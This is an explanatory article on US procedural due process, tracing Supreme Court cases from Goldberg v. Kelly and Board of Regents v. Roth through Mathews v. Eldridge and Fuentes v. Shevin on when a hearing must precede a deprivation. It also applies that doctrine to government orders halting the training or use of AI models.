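# Cases where the Supreme Court required a hearing before deprivation

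## What does due process require before the government takes something away?

Procedural due process is the part of American constitutional law that sets out how a government must treat a person before it takes away something the law protects. It centers on notice of what officials intend and a chance to answer them in front of someone impartial. From 1969 to 1993, the US Supreme Court decided a line of cases about whether officials could stop a welfare payment, seize a family's furniture or take a house, and listen to the person only afterwards. In each case, the Court held that some kind of hearing had to come first. The cases also bear on a newer kind of government act, an order to stop training or using an artificial intelligence (AI) model.

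### The two clauses

The requirement comes from two clauses of the Constitution. Under the Fifth Amendment, ratified on December 15, 1791 (National Constitution Center, *Fifth Amendment*), no person may "be deprived of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Under the Fourteenth, ratified in 1868, no state may "deprive any person of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". The Fifth applies to the federal government and the Fourteenth to state governments, as Annenberg Classroom's *Fifth Amendment* explains. Cities, school boards and state universities count as part of the state.

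The Supreme Court reads the same procedural limits into both due process clauses, according to the Constitution Annotated's *Fourteenth Amendment* (2022), a Library of Congress commentary. A ruling about a Wisconsin wage law can therefore help decide what a federal agency may do. The word "person" covers companies and foreigners within US territory as well as citizens, as Justia's *Due Process* notes.

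Neither clause restrains private parties. A company that withdraws its own product may break a contract with its customers, but it does not violate due process. Due process applies when a private party gets a court and a sheriff to seize property, because state officials are then taking part.

The government can still take a person's house if it holds a fair hearing and proves its case. The Court has said that procedural due process rules are meant to protect people "not from the deprivation, but from the mistaken or unjustified deprivation" of what they have.

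Courts work through three questions in order:

1. Does the person have a protected interest?
2. Has the government deprived the person of it?
3. If so, what process is due, and must it come before the deprivation or can it come after?

A person has a due process claim only if the government deprives them of a protected interest, however badly its decision hurts them.

### What counts as a protected interest

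The due process clauses apply only when a person has a protected interest at stake, meaning "life, liberty, or property". For a long time courts took property to mean land, goods and money, and treated most of what government hands out as a privilege, which the government owed nobody and could end however it liked. In 1892 Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, ruled against a policeman who had lost his job over political activity, writing that the man had "no constitutional right to be a policeman".

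That view gave way in the 1960s and 1970s. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court treated welfare benefits as "a matter of statutory entitlement" for people who qualify. In a footnote, the Court drew on the law professor Charles Reich, who had pointed out that much modern wealth takes this form, such as professional licenses, airline routes, television channels, and long-term defense contracts.

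Two years later, in a case the claimant lost, the Court gave its fullest answer to the question of which benefits due process protects. Wisconsin State University-Oshkosh had hired David Roth to teach political science for one academic year, from September 1, 1968 to June 30, 1969. During that year the university's president told him that it would not rehire him, but gave him no reason or hearing. The lower courts held that Roth's interest in keeping his job outweighed the university's interest in deciding quickly, and ordered the university to give him a reason and a hearing.

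In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by five votes to three. They had erred by first considering how much the person stood to lose. That helps decide what form a hearing takes, but whether due process applies at all depends on the nature of the interest. To have a property interest in a benefit, a person needs "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to it, not just a wish for it or a one-sided expectation of getting it.

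Such claims come from "an independent source such as state law", not from the Constitution. When a statute grants a benefit to everyone who meets certain conditions, or lets officials end it only for stated reasons, it gives people a claim they can rely on. The Constitution protects that claim as property, so officials cannot end the benefit without due process.

Wisconsin gave teachers tenure after four years, and the university could discharge a tenured teacher only "for cause upon written charges". A tenured teacher therefore had a property interest in his job indefinitely. Roth did not have tenure, and his appointment gave him a property interest in his job only until June 30, 1969.

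The entitlement can be informal. In the companion case, *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), a professor had worked for several years at a public college that had no tenure system, and the Court accepted that the college's rules and understandings could still amount to tenure. People also do not have to prove that they qualify before they get a hearing. The welfare recipients in *Goldberg* had not yet shown that they were eligible, but they could try to do so at the hearing.

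A due process claim usually fails when officials have discretion over whether to provide the benefit. In *Town of Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), a woman had a restraining order against her estranged husband, and the law appeared to require police to enforce it. But the Court doubted that she had an enforceable right, because police have traditionally had discretion over arrests even under laws that sound mandatory.

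Justice William O. Douglas objected in *Roth* that refusing to renew a teacher's contract is much the same as firing him and can permanently damage his career. Roth had publicly criticized the university for suspending 94 black students without determining individual guilt. Douglas wrote that without a statement of reasons, a teacher could guard against punishment for speech only by suing.

The objection has force, because under *Roth* the people with the least legal security get the least procedure, and a legislature can avoid hearings by making a benefit discretionary from the start. But it cannot grant an entitlement and then decide for itself how little procedure will protect it. Six justices rejected that approach in *Arnett v. Kennedy* (1974), and the Court has since treated the minimum procedure as a matter of federal constitutional law.

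Liberty includes freedom from jail, but also the freedom to make contracts and to work in an ordinary occupation. The Court noted in *Roth* that the case would have been different had the state accused Roth of dishonesty or barred him from every other state university. Damage to reputation alone does not amount to a loss of liberty, though. The Constitution Annotated contrasts two cases. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), officials could label a person an excessive drinker and thereby take away the right to buy alcohol, and the Court required a hearing. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the police circulated a man's name and photograph to merchants on a list of "active shoplifters". He lost no legal right, and the Court found no protected interest. Lawyers use the term "stigma-plus" for cases like *Constantineau*, in which the government damages a person's reputation and also removes a legal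 right or status.

### What counts as a deprivation

A deprivation is a government act that takes away or impairs a protected interest, even partly or temporarily. In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a lien on a man's house required due process even though he could still live there, because "temporary or partial impairments" are enough.

The right to a hearing has limits. The Court held in *Daniels v. Williams* (1986) that a loss caused by an official's simple carelessness is not a deprivation under the Due Process Clause. Nor does anyone have a right to a personal hearing before a legislature passes a general law or an agency issues a general regulation, although courts look harder when a regulation falls on an identifiable class of people. A company therefore has a weaker claim to a hearing over a statute that restricts every AI developer than over an official's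 letter that names it alone.

### What process is due, and when

The government must give notice by a method reasonably likely to reach the person, and the notice must explain what officials propose and what the person can do to prevent it. A prior hearing is notice plus a chance to respond before the deprivation takes effect. It can be anything from a written reply to a proceeding much like a trial. A later hearing lets the person contest the deprivation after it has taken effect. Summary action is government action that takes effect before any hearing.

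Summary action often follows an *ex parte* decision, which a judge or official makes after hearing only one side. For example, an officer may swear to facts in a document that a magistrate reads and signs, and the owner learns of the decision when the sheriff arrives. Justice Felix Frankfurter distrusted any "secret, one-sided determination of facts decisive of rights", and later cases often quote him.

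The standard method for deciding how much process is due dates from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the justices let the government stop disability benefits before a full evidentiary hearing. Courts weigh three considerations, now known as the Mathews factors:

- "the private interest that will be affected by the official action", or what the person stands to lose;
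- "the risk of an erroneous deprivation" under the procedures that officials already follow, together with "the probable value, if any, of additional or substitute procedural safeguards";
- "the Government's interest, including the function involved", which takes in "the fiscal and administrative burdens that the additional or substitute procedural requirement would entail".

If a city tows a parked car and the owner can pay a fee and drive it away the same afternoon, the private interest is modest. A refund with interest would repair a mistake, so the hearing can wait. If the city will hold the car for a month and the owner needs it to get to work, winning at the end of the month would not restore a job lost in the meantime, so the hearing must come earlier.

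The risk of error depends on why the city is towing. Anyone can see that a car is blocking a fire hydrant, so the owner could add little by arguing before the tow. But if the city is towing for unpaid tickets, the owner may have paid them, or a previous owner may have run them up, and an inexpensive letter sent a week earlier would let the owner point out the mistake.

The government's interest in acting first also depends on the facts. A car blocking a hydrant is an immediate danger, while a legally parked car with old tickets can usually stay another week without harming anyone. However, an owner who is warned might drive the ticketed car out of reach, a reason for acting first that doesn't apply to property that can't be moved.

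In *City of Los Angeles v. David* (2003), the city towed a man's car, and he paid $134.50 to get it back. He could not get a hearing on the fee until 27 days after the tow. The Court upheld the delay because he had lost only the use of the money, a wait of about a month was unlikely to cause serious factual mistakes, and much faster hearings would burden the city.

The Supreme Court has required a hearing before some driver's license suspensions but not others. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), it held that a state had to let a driver contest fault before suspending his license after an accident. In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), it required no prior hearing because the suspension followed automatically from a number of past convictions, which left no facts to dispute. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), it also let a state suspend first when a driver arrested for drunk driving refused a breath test, citing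 the leeway it had long given states over public health and safety.

A prior hearing is the default. In *Roth*, the U.S. Supreme Court called the right to a prior hearing "paramount" and described the exceptions as "rare and extraordinary". The classic exceptions are seizing contaminated food, collecting taxes and taking enemy property in wartime.

Outside such settled categories, the government generally has to point to exigent circumstances, meaning facts showing that waiting for a hearing would cause serious harm or defeat the purpose of acting. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this requirement strictly to land and houses, requiring the government to show that milder measures, such as a restraining order, would not protect its interests. The majority considered only the government's interest in acting *before* the hearing, not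 the general importance of its program.

The general rule that a hearing must come before a deprivation still holds, but it is weaker than the language of *Roth* suggests. In a footnote to *Roth*, the Court said that the right to some prior hearing does not depend on a narrow balancing of interests. Four years later, *Mathews* made balancing the ordinary method for deciding both when a hearing must occur and what form it must take. The majority in *Good* combined the two approaches, starting from the general rule and then using the *Mathews* factors to test whether an exception was justified. The rule also burdens the government less than it sounds, since the Court said in *Mathews* that "something less than an evidentiary hearing" is ordinarily enough before an agency acts.

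### The main cases

- 1969, *Sniadach v. Family Finance Corp.*: a creditor may not freeze a worker's wages before notice and a hearing.
- 1970, *Goldberg v. Kelly*: a state may not stop welfare payments before an evidentiary hearing.
- 1972, *Fuentes v. Shevin*: a seller may not have household goods seized through an *ex parte* application to a court clerk.
- 1975, *North Georgia Finishing v. Di-Chem*: a creditor may not freeze a company's bank account without a prior hearing or adequate substitute safeguards.
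- 1985, *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill*: a public employer must let an employee with job protection respond before dismissal.
- 1991, *Connecticut v. Doehr*: a person who is suing may not put a lien on the other side's home without a prior hearing, unless there are exigent circumstances.
- 1993, *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property*: the federal government may not seize a house for forfeiture without a prior hearing, with the same exception.

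*Sniadach*, *Fuentes*, *Di-Chem* and *Doehr* concern prejudgment remedies, which are seizures or liens that a plaintiff obtains before the court decides the case. In *Goldberg*, *Loudermill* and *Good*, the government acted on its own behalf.

### Three kinds of AI halt

An AI halt is a binding government order to stop or suspend the training of an AI model, or its use by some or all users. A request the developer can refuse is not a halt, nor is a developer's own decision to switch off a model.

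An order can stop a training run, the long computation in which a developer builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data. The public cannot use the model yet, so the immediate loss falls mainly on the developer, who has idle computers and an unfinished product.

An order can instead withdraw a model that people already use. The developer loses the income from it, and customers lose a tool they may have built into their work, even if they had no part in whatever prompted the order.

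An order can also restrict who may use a model, for instance by barring foreign customers or everyone without a permit. This is the mildest of the three in principle, but a developer that cannot tell forbidden users from permitted ones may have to switch the model off for everyone.

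## Why did welfare have to be paid until a hearing?

*Goldberg v. Kelly* began when John Kelly and other New York City residents sued officials who had stopped or were about to stop their welfare payments. Of the 20 named plaintiffs, 14 depended on Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), which the states ran with help from federal grants. The other six received Home Relief, a program funded entirely by New York's state and local governments for people who could not support themselves or get support elsewhere. In early 1968, the city's welfare rolls were growing by about 14,000 people a month, according to Legal Aid History's *Goldberg v. Kelly (1970)*.

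Some of the plaintiffs disputed the facts. The city cut off Juan DeJesus because he refused counseling and rehabilitation for drug addiction, but he said he did not use drugs. Others disputed how a rule applied to them. Altagracia Guzman feared losing her AFDC payments because she would not help the city sue her estranged husband, and she argued that the policy requiring her help did not apply to her.

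When the plaintiffs sued, no rule required notice or a hearing of any kind before officials stopped payments. The state and city adopted a procedure soon afterwards, and the plaintiffs then argued that it fell short. It worked as follows:

1. A caseworker who doubted that someone was still eligible discussed those doubts with the recipient.
2. If the doubts remained, the caseworker recommended to a supervisor that payments stop.
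3. If the supervisor agreed, he sent the recipient a letter giving the reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the record, and could send in a written statement prepared with a lawyer's or anyone else's help.
4. If the higher official agreed too, payments stopped immediately.
5. The recipient could then ask for a "fair hearing" before an independent state officer, with live evidence and cross-examination. A recipient who won received all the money wrongly withheld, and one who lost could go to court.

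State rules called for the fair hearing within 10 working days of the request and a decision within another 12, but officials did not keep to those limits.

New York therefore already offered a prior hearing in the broad sense, but recipients could not speak to the official who made the final decision, or question the people whose statements he relied on, until after their payments stopped. State regulations allowed the city to choose a procedure with a personal appearance, but it chose one conducted in writing.

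### Brennan's argument

Justice William Brennan wrote for a majority of five. The city did not dispute that due process applied to welfare, or that recipients were owed an evidentiary hearing at some point. The U.S. Supreme Court had to decide only whether that hearing must come before payments stopped.

Brennan reasoned that because welfare was an entitlement, how much procedure a recipient should get depended on whether the harm of losing the payments outweighed the government's interest in acting quickly.

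Justice Brennan thought the harm of cutting off welfare was exceptional. Welfare pays for food, clothing, housing and medical care, and a recipient by definition has little else to live on. If officials cut off someone who is in fact eligible, that person may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits" for them to correct the mistake. Back payments months later cannot make up for missed meals. The mistake also becomes harder to correct, because a person who has to find food each day has little time to fight a welfare department. Brennan added that these departments had difficulty deciding eligibility correctly.

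The city replied that stopping payments promptly saved public money. Holding hearings only afterwards also reduced their number, because most people accepted the decision without a challenge. Brennan agreed that prior hearings would cost money, and that the city would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people before their hearings. But he thought officials could limit the cost by holding hearings quickly and using their staff efficiently. The public also had an interest in paying eligible people without interruption, for the same reasons it had created welfare.

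Justice Brennan thought a written reply was not enough because most recipients lacked the education to write effectively and could not get professional help. Speaking in person would also let them notice what worried the official and respond to it, instead of having to guess. Many cases depended on whether someone was telling the truth, which is hard to judge on paper. He did not trust the caseworker to present the recipient's side, because the caseworker had usually gathered the evidence against them.

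Brennan's argument is strongest on the harm of waiting and weakest on cost. He gave no figures on what the hearings would cost or how often officials cut off eligible people. He argued instead that leaving a family with no income is a different kind of harm from a loss to the government's budget. That reasoning is persuasive for welfare but gives little guidance for benefits that people need less urgently.

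### What the hearing had to include

The Court required seven things before payments could stop:

- timely notice that explained the reasons in detail;
- a chance for the recipient to present evidence and arguments orally to the decision maker;
- a chance to confront and cross-examine adverse witnesses;
- permission to bring a lawyer;
- a decision based only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing;
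- a statement of the reasons and the evidence behind the decision;
- an impartial decision maker, who had not taken part in the decision under review.

The hearing before payments stopped only had to test whether the department had valid grounds to stop them. The Court did not require a trial, since the full fair hearing would still be available later. Officials did not need to keep a complete record, write a full opinion, make formal findings or follow a set order of proof. They did not have to provide a lawyer for a recipient who could not afford one. An official with some earlier involvement in the case could conduct the hearing, provided he had not helped make the decision under review. Seven days' notice was generally enough, though some cases might require more. A state that preferred to hold only one hearing could continue paying until the fair hearing was over.

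In Brennan's opinion, the Court did not decide whether written submissions would be enough when the parties disagreed only about the law, because these plaintiffs disputed the facts or how the rules applied to them.

On the same day, the Supreme Court applied the ruling to old-age benefits in California in *Wheeler v. Montgomery* (1970). Officials there gave recipients three days' notice and let them discuss the matter informally with a caseworker before the cutoff. The Court held that this was also inadequate because recipients could not present oral evidence or cross-examine witnesses at an evidentiary hearing.

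### The "blacklisted government contractor"

Brennan limited his reasoning. He wrote that the threat to a person's survival was "a factor not present in the case of the blacklisted government contractor", a dismissed government employee, a taxpayer refused an exemption or "virtually anyone else" who loses a government entitlement. In a footnote, he listed the disqualification of a contractor, along with the seizure of spoiled food and mislabeled vitamins, as examples of summary action followed by a hearing.

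Under the passage, the main reason that welfare recipients won does not apply to companies. A company that loses government business can usually draw on savings, borrow or sell to other customers while it contests the decision, and money can make up for much of what it loses. When the government blacklists a company, as it did the AI developer Anthropic in 2026, government lawyers can cite *Goldberg* to argue that the company is not in the position of a destitute family.

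The passage leaves open whether a company is entitled to a prior hearing. Brennan was explaining why welfare recipients needed an *evidentiary* hearing before the cutoff, and a company might still be owed a lighter one. He mentioned the dismissed employee in the same sentence as the contractor, yet in *Loudermill* the Court later required a chance to respond before dismissal. In *Di-Chem* it protected a company's bank account. A company therefore has to rely on arguments other than need, such as a high risk of error or the lack of any reason to hurry. A small supplier with a single government customer could also argue that it would not survive the wait, but it would have to persuade the court to make an exception to Brennan's general description.

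### The dissents

Justice Hugo Black, one of three dissenters, objected to treating welfare as property. He called the payments "gratuities" and found it strange to say that a promise of charity belonged to someone whom the government believed was not entitled to it. He also compared the case to a contract dispute, in which a party that decides it no longer owes money can stop paying and wait for the other to sue. Black knew of no law that would make that party keep paying someone who could never return the money if he lost the case.

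The comparison shows how unusual the ruling was, but it leaves out Brennan's reason for it. The ordinary creditor in Black's example can usually survive until the lawsuit ends, while a welfare recipient whose aid is cut off may have nothing to live on.

Black's broader complaint was that the majority had turned its own view of fairness into constitutional law. He argued that when the Court weighed a recipient's need against the government's costs, there was "nothing that indicates what tomorrow's balance will be". *Mathews* supported his point six years later, when the Court weighed similar interests and ruled for the government.

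He also predicted that the ruling would hurt the poor. A recipient would go hungry waiting for a court to review the case just as he would waiting for an administrative hearing, so the same reasoning would eventually require payments to continue through years of litigation. It would also require free lawyers, since a right to hire a lawyer is of little use to someone with no money. Officials would investigate every new applicant exhaustively because they could not easily stop payments once they had started. Needy people would then wait longer for their first payment, and "many will never get on the rolls".

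The first half of Black's prediction did not come true in the six years before *Mathews*. In that case, the Court said *Goldberg* was still the only case in which it had required a hearing close to a judicial trial. This also weakens the second half of the prediction, because a mistaken grant costs much less if officials can correct it after a prompt hearing than if they must keep paying during years of appeals. Black was still right that any procedure that makes a benefit harder to end gives officials a reason to be more careful about granting it, but neither he nor Brennan had evidence of how large this effect was.

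Jason Parkin describes a different practical problem in *Adaptable Due Process*. The 1996 federal welfare law gave agencies new incentives to cut their rolls, and its work requirements moved more recipients into jobs. Some recipients now risk losing their jobs if they miss work to attend a hearing. Cuts to legal services also made recipients unlikely to have a lawyer. A hearing that suited recipients in 1970 may protect today's recipients less well, even if the agency follows every step Brennan listed.

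Chief Justice Warren Burger, whom Black joined, thought the Court should have waited. Federal regulations due to take effect in July 1970 would continue AFDC payments until the end of a fair hearing and provide lawyers, which went further than the majority did. Burger saw no reason to set a constitutional rule while agencies were still experimenting and could correct their own mistakes more easily. The majority answered in part that the regulations would not cover New York's Home Relief program. Justice Potter Stewart also dissented, finding no constitutional violation in the existing procedures, according to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases.

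### Why disability benefits could stop first

George Eldridge began receiving Social Security disability benefits in June 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain, and doctors later found he had diabetes. In March 1972, a state agency sent him a questionnaire about his health. It also obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant. The agency then sent him a letter saying that his disability appeared to have ended, giving its reasons, and offering him time to send more information. Eldridge wrote back that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence that he was disabled. The agency disagreed, and his benefits stopped after July.

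Eldridge could have asked the agency to reconsider and then requested an evidentiary hearing. Instead he sued, arguing that *Goldberg* required a hearing before the agency cut off his benefits. Two lower courts agreed. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), the Supreme Court reversed them 6–2, with Brennan among the dissenters.

The procedure Eldridge received before his disability payments stopped was much like the one the Court had found inadequate for welfare in New York. In both programs, officials wrote to the recipient with their reasons, invited a written reply, stopped payments and offered a full hearing later, with back pay for anyone who won. Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote the majority opinion, had to show why the same kind of procedure was adequate for disability benefits.

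In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), Justice Powell first compared how much recipients needed disability benefits and welfare. Workers qualified for disability benefits because they could not work, regardless of their savings, private insurance or family income. Powell therefore reasoned that losing these benefits would hurt the typical recipient less than losing welfare would hurt someone who depended on it. He added that a disabled worker who fell into poverty could apply for food stamps or other aid.

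Powell acknowledged some of the difficulty with this part of the opinion. Unlike a dismissed employee, a disabled worker has little chance of finding even a temporary job while he waits, and the wait from the cutoff to a decision after a hearing was more than a year. Government statistics from 1965 put the median income of a disabled worker's family at $2,836 a year and its median savings and other liquid assets at $940. Unions supporting Eldridge also pointed out that the federal welfare program for disabled people used the same definition of disability, so a person who lost disability benefits would be ineligible for that program too. Powell answered that state and local welfare remained available. For families at the median, the difference from *Goldberg* was probably smaller than the contrast between "need" and "no need" suggests.

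His argument about the evidence is stronger. Welfare officials might have to decide whether a witness was lying about who lived in an apartment, whereas disability officials mostly read medical reports, X-rays and test results. Doctors can explain their findings in writing better than most welfare recipients could explain their circumstances. The agency's questionnaire also identified the information that mattered, and disability recipients could have a representative inspect the whole file before replying. An oral hearing would therefore add less to the accuracy of disability decisions.

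The lower court had replied that disability can involve conflicting medical opinions and subjective judgments, and Eldridge's anxiety and back trouble were hard to measure. But Powell judged procedures by how they worked in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". A person whose case depends on credibility may therefore get only the procedure that suits most other cases.

Finally, Powell expected prior hearings to be expensive. If benefits continued until the hearing, nearly everyone facing a cutoff would have reason to request one, and the government would recover little of what it paid to people who lost. Since welfare budgets are limited, some of that money might come "out of the pockets of the deserving". He also gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who designed the procedures.

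### How often were the decisions wrong?

The parties' figures for how often reviewers reversed decisions to stop disability benefits ranged from 3.3 percent to 58.6 percent. They disagreed mainly about which cases to count.

The 58.6 percent reversal rate covered only appeals by people who had already lost on reconsideration. When the Court counted all the decisions against recipients, including the many that nobody appealed, the rate fell to 12.2 percent. About three-quarters of those reversals came at the reconsideration stage, where the median wait was only two months. Without the reconsideration reversals, the rate was 3.3 percent.

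Out of 1,000 decisions to cut someone off, reviewers would eventually reverse about 122, roughly 89 on reconsideration and 33 at a later stage. If all the figures describe the same group of people, only about 56 of the 1,000 pursued their cases to that later stage, and 33 of them won.

Each figure misstates the risk of error. People with strong cases are more likely to continue appealing, so the 58.6 percent figure overstates how often the agency was wrong overall. The 12.2 percent figure counts every unchallenged decision as correct, although some people probably gave up because they were ill or discouraged or did not understand the process. The 3.3 percent figure has the same flaw and also leaves out people who wrongly went without benefits for a couple of months and then won on reconsideration.

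The best base depends on who would ask for a prior hearing. If only a determined few did, they would resemble the people who already appealed, and more than half might win. But if nearly everyone asked because their benefits would continue in the meantime, as Powell expected, the share who won would probably be much lower, and the government would pay for many more hearings for each mistake it prevented.

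Powell treated the figures as relevant but not decisive, partly because recipients could submit new evidence at every stage. The agency ordered fresh medical examinations in about 30 to 40 percent of appealed cases, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence available at the time. This reasoning is fair, but it can also support the recipients. If new evidence often changed the result, a better hearing before the cutoff might have brought some of it out earlier. The Court needed to estimate how many mistakes an *oral* hearing would have prevented, and none of the figures measured that.

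### Mashaw's criticism and a reply

Judith Resnik argues in *Constituting Security and Fairness* that the Court began to retreat from its earlier protection of benefits in *Mathews*. The balancing method used in that case drew criticism almost immediately. In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* (1976), the law professor Jerry Mashaw argued that the Court had concentrated on technique and neglected the values due process is supposed to serve.

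His best-known objection is that, under the Mathews factors, a hearing matters only as a way to avoid mistakes. People also care about being heard when officials decide something important about their lives, and a person shut out of the decision suffers a "loss of that dignity and self-respect" even if the result is correct. On this view, Eldridge had a reason to want to speak to the person deciding his case even if doctors' reports would have settled it, and that reason doesn't clearly fit any of the Mathews factors.

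Other critics doubt that judges can weigh the factors at all, because a family's hardship, a percentage risk of error and an agency's budget have no common unit. In *Technological Due Process*, Danielle Citron raises a related difficulty with automated benefit decisions. Finding out how a computer system reached one wrong decision can be very expensive, but doing so may correct thousands of others. A court that weighs costs and benefits for a single claimant will tend to miss most of the benefit.

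Lawson, Ferguson and Montero (2005), in *Oh Lord, Please Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood*, offer the best reply. They agree that the factors are useless as a formula for deciding cases, but argue that the Court never meant them to be one. The constitutional question is still whether a procedure is fair, and the factors give lawyers and judges a common vocabulary for arguing about it. The Court said only that due process "generally" requires considering the factors, which does not prevent a judge from also considering dignity.

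They support this reading with the origin of the test. The three factors came from the government's brief, and the main union brief supporting Eldridge accepted them. The government's lawyers emphasized accuracy to win the case, because they thought they could show that oral hearings would add little to medical evidence. They had probably given little thought to whether accuracy was the only purpose of a hearing.

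The reply defends the 1976 opinion better than it defends how courts have since used it. As Lawson and colleagues concede, by 1981 the Supreme Court was describing the factors as elements to be balanced for a net weight, and in 2004 it called them a "test" when deciding what hearing to give an American citizen held as an enemy combatant. Someone who wants a prior hearing today still has to argue mainly that it would prevent mistakes at a reasonable cost. This may be less of a problem for a company than for a person like Eldridge, because a company has a weaker claim to personal dignity and more to gain from showing that officials got the facts wrong.

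## Why could creditors not seize wages, goods and bank accounts first?

Between 1969 and 1975, the Supreme Court also decided four cases in which private creditors had used prejudgment remedies against people or companies they said owed them money. It ruled for the debtor in three. In the fourth, it accepted a seizure without a prior hearing because the state had added other safeguards.

### Half of a worker's pay

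Creditors use garnishment to reach money that someone else owes the debtor. The court orders that third party, usually an employer or a bank, to hold the money until the lawsuit ends. In Wisconsin in November 1966, a finance company garnished the wages of a worker named Sniadach, claiming she owed $420 on a promissory note (a written promise to pay). Her employer owed her $63.18 in wages. It agreed to give her half to live on and held the other $31.59 for the court.

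No judge reviewed the creditor's claim before Sniadach's employer froze her wages. The creditor's lawyer got a summons from a court clerk and delivered it to the employer, which then froze them. State law gave the creditor ten days after that to notify Sniadach, although she heard the same day. A month later she asked a court to dismiss the garnishment, and a judge refused almost four months after that.

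In *Sniadach v. Family Finance Corp.* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a procedure that let creditors have a worker's wages frozen before a hearing. Justice Douglas wrote that it could "drive a wage-earning family to the wall". He also worried that it pressured people to pay debts they might not owe. A worker who needed her wages could not hold out for a trial, so the creditor could collect without proving its case. If the debt was small, she would probably pay it, along with the creditor's legal fees, to get her wages released. If it was large, she would often sign a new payment schedule that included the fees.

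Justice Black dissented, noting that Sniadach had not denied owing the money, and had not shown that she was poor or that her employer might fire her. He calculated that the interest on her frozen wages, at 10 percent a year, would be about $3. He complained that Douglas had relied on speeches by members of Congress to strike down a policy that only legislators should change. Black was right that the evidence of hardship concerned wage earners in general. But in *Mathews* the Court also reasoned from typical cases, and that reasoning helped the government.

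Justice John Harlan joined the majority because Sniadach had lost the use of her money while the lawsuit continued, and the loss was more than trivial. He thought this loss entitled her to notice and a prior hearing on whether the creditor's claim was at least probably valid, even if it caused no hardship.

Douglas's opinion could be read as applying only to wages, which he called "a specialized type of property", but Harlan's reasoning covered almost anything a creditor might seize. Lower courts disagreed about how broadly the ruling applied, and the Supreme Court took up the question three years later.

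### The stove and the stereo

Margarita Fuentes, who lived in Florida, bought a gas stove and a service policy from the Firestone Tire and Rubber Company on monthly installments. A few months later she bought a stereo from Firestone, also on installments. The stove and stereo together cost about $500, plus more than $100 in finance charges. Firestone kept legal title until she finished paying, but she had the right to keep and use the goods as long as she paid on time.

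She paid for more than a year. When she still owed about $200, she and Firestone disagreed about the servicing of the stove. The company sued in small-claims court to recover both the stove and the stereo, saying she had refused to make the remaining payments.

Firestone also applied for a writ of replevin, a court order to recover particular goods from someone who is wrongfully holding them. The company filled in the blanks on a form, and the court clerk signed and stamped it. Later that day, a deputy sheriff and a Firestone agent went to Fuentes's home and took the stove and the stereo. She had not yet received a summons telling her about the lawsuit.

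Florida required the creditor to state that it was entitled to the goods, but not to give any evidence. The creditor also had to post a bond for at least double the value of the goods, as a guarantee that it would compensate the buyer if it lost the case. The sheriff was supposed to keep the goods for three days, during which the buyer could recover them by posting her own bond for double their value. Fuentes said that nobody told her this and that the deputy gave the goods to Firestone immediately. She also said that the county's small-claims courts had handled 442 such seizures in 1969, and that no buyer had used the recovery provision.

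The Court heard her case with a challenge to a Pennsylvania law that required even less of the person who wanted the goods. He had to swear to their value and post a bond for twice that amount, but he did not have to claim a right to them or start a lawsuit. Anyone who lost goods this way had to begin proceedings to get a hearing.

Three of the four people who challenged the Pennsylvania law had bought a bed, a table and other household goods on installments. The fourth, Rosa Washington, was in a custody dispute with her former husband, a deputy sheriff who knew the replevin forms. He obtained a writ for their son's clothes, furniture and toys.

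In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down both laws by four votes to three. Justices Lewis Powell and William Rehnquist had joined the Court after it heard the arguments and did not take part.

### Why a later hearing was not enough

Justice Stewart, writing for the majority, accepted that a court could return the goods and award damages after a later hearing. But he thought the main purpose of a hearing was to prevent unfair and mistaken seizures, so it had to come "at a time when the deprivation can still be prevented". The danger of a mistake was especially great when the state acted on the word of a private party who stood to gain.

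He also thought that history did not support the two states' laws. In medieval England, a tenant could use replevin to get back goods that a landlord had seized for a debt. If the landlord claimed to own the goods, the sheriff could hold a quick inquiry into who owned them before handing them over. Florida and Pennsylvania still allowed seizure before the case was decided, but they had dropped this inquiry.

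Stewart then dealt with four reasons for treating these seizures as exempt from the usual rule.

Stewart held that even a temporary loss required a hearing, and that the Constitution draws "no bright lines around three-day, 10-day or 50-day deprivations". The length of the loss could affect only how formal the hearing had to be. A hearing was still required if the buyer could recover her stove by posting a bond, because she would have to give up other property to do so. Fuentes was entitled to a hearing even though Firestone held the title, because she had paid for the right to use the goods.

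**The right to a hearing was not limited to necessities.** The lower courts had read *Sniadach* and *Goldberg* as protecting only necessities such as wages and welfare. Stewart replied that the driver's license in *Bell v. Burson* had not been a necessity of that kind either. He also thought judges should not decide which of a family's purchases were important enough to protect. The Fourteenth Amendment refers to "property" in general, and a family may need a stove or a bed as much as a license.

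**The creditor had posted a bond.** Stewart replied that a bond tests only "the strength of the applicant's own belief in his rights". People often sue because they are sincerely mistaken, which is why courts listen to both sides. He added in a footnote that a bond may not even test sincerity, because a seller who knows that a customer has little education and no lawyer may expect to seize goods without a challenge.

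The buyers had signed contracts that allowed the seller to "take back" or "repossess" the goods if the buyer missed a payment. The Court had recently enforced a waiver of due process rights in *D. H. Overmyer Co. v. Frick Co.* (1972), but two corporations had negotiated that waiver through their lawyers. Fuentes and the other buyers had signed printed forms with the relevant words in small type and no explanation. Stewart did not need to decide whether they had understood the words, because the contracts specified when a seller could recover the goods but not how, and did not mention giving up a hearing.

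Stewart allowed officials to seize property before a hearing in "extraordinary situations", such as when food was contaminated or property was needed in wartime. In each case, the seizure was directly necessary to secure an important governmental or general public interest, and there was a special need for very prompt action. A government official had also determined, under a narrowly drawn statute, that the particular seizure was necessary and justified.

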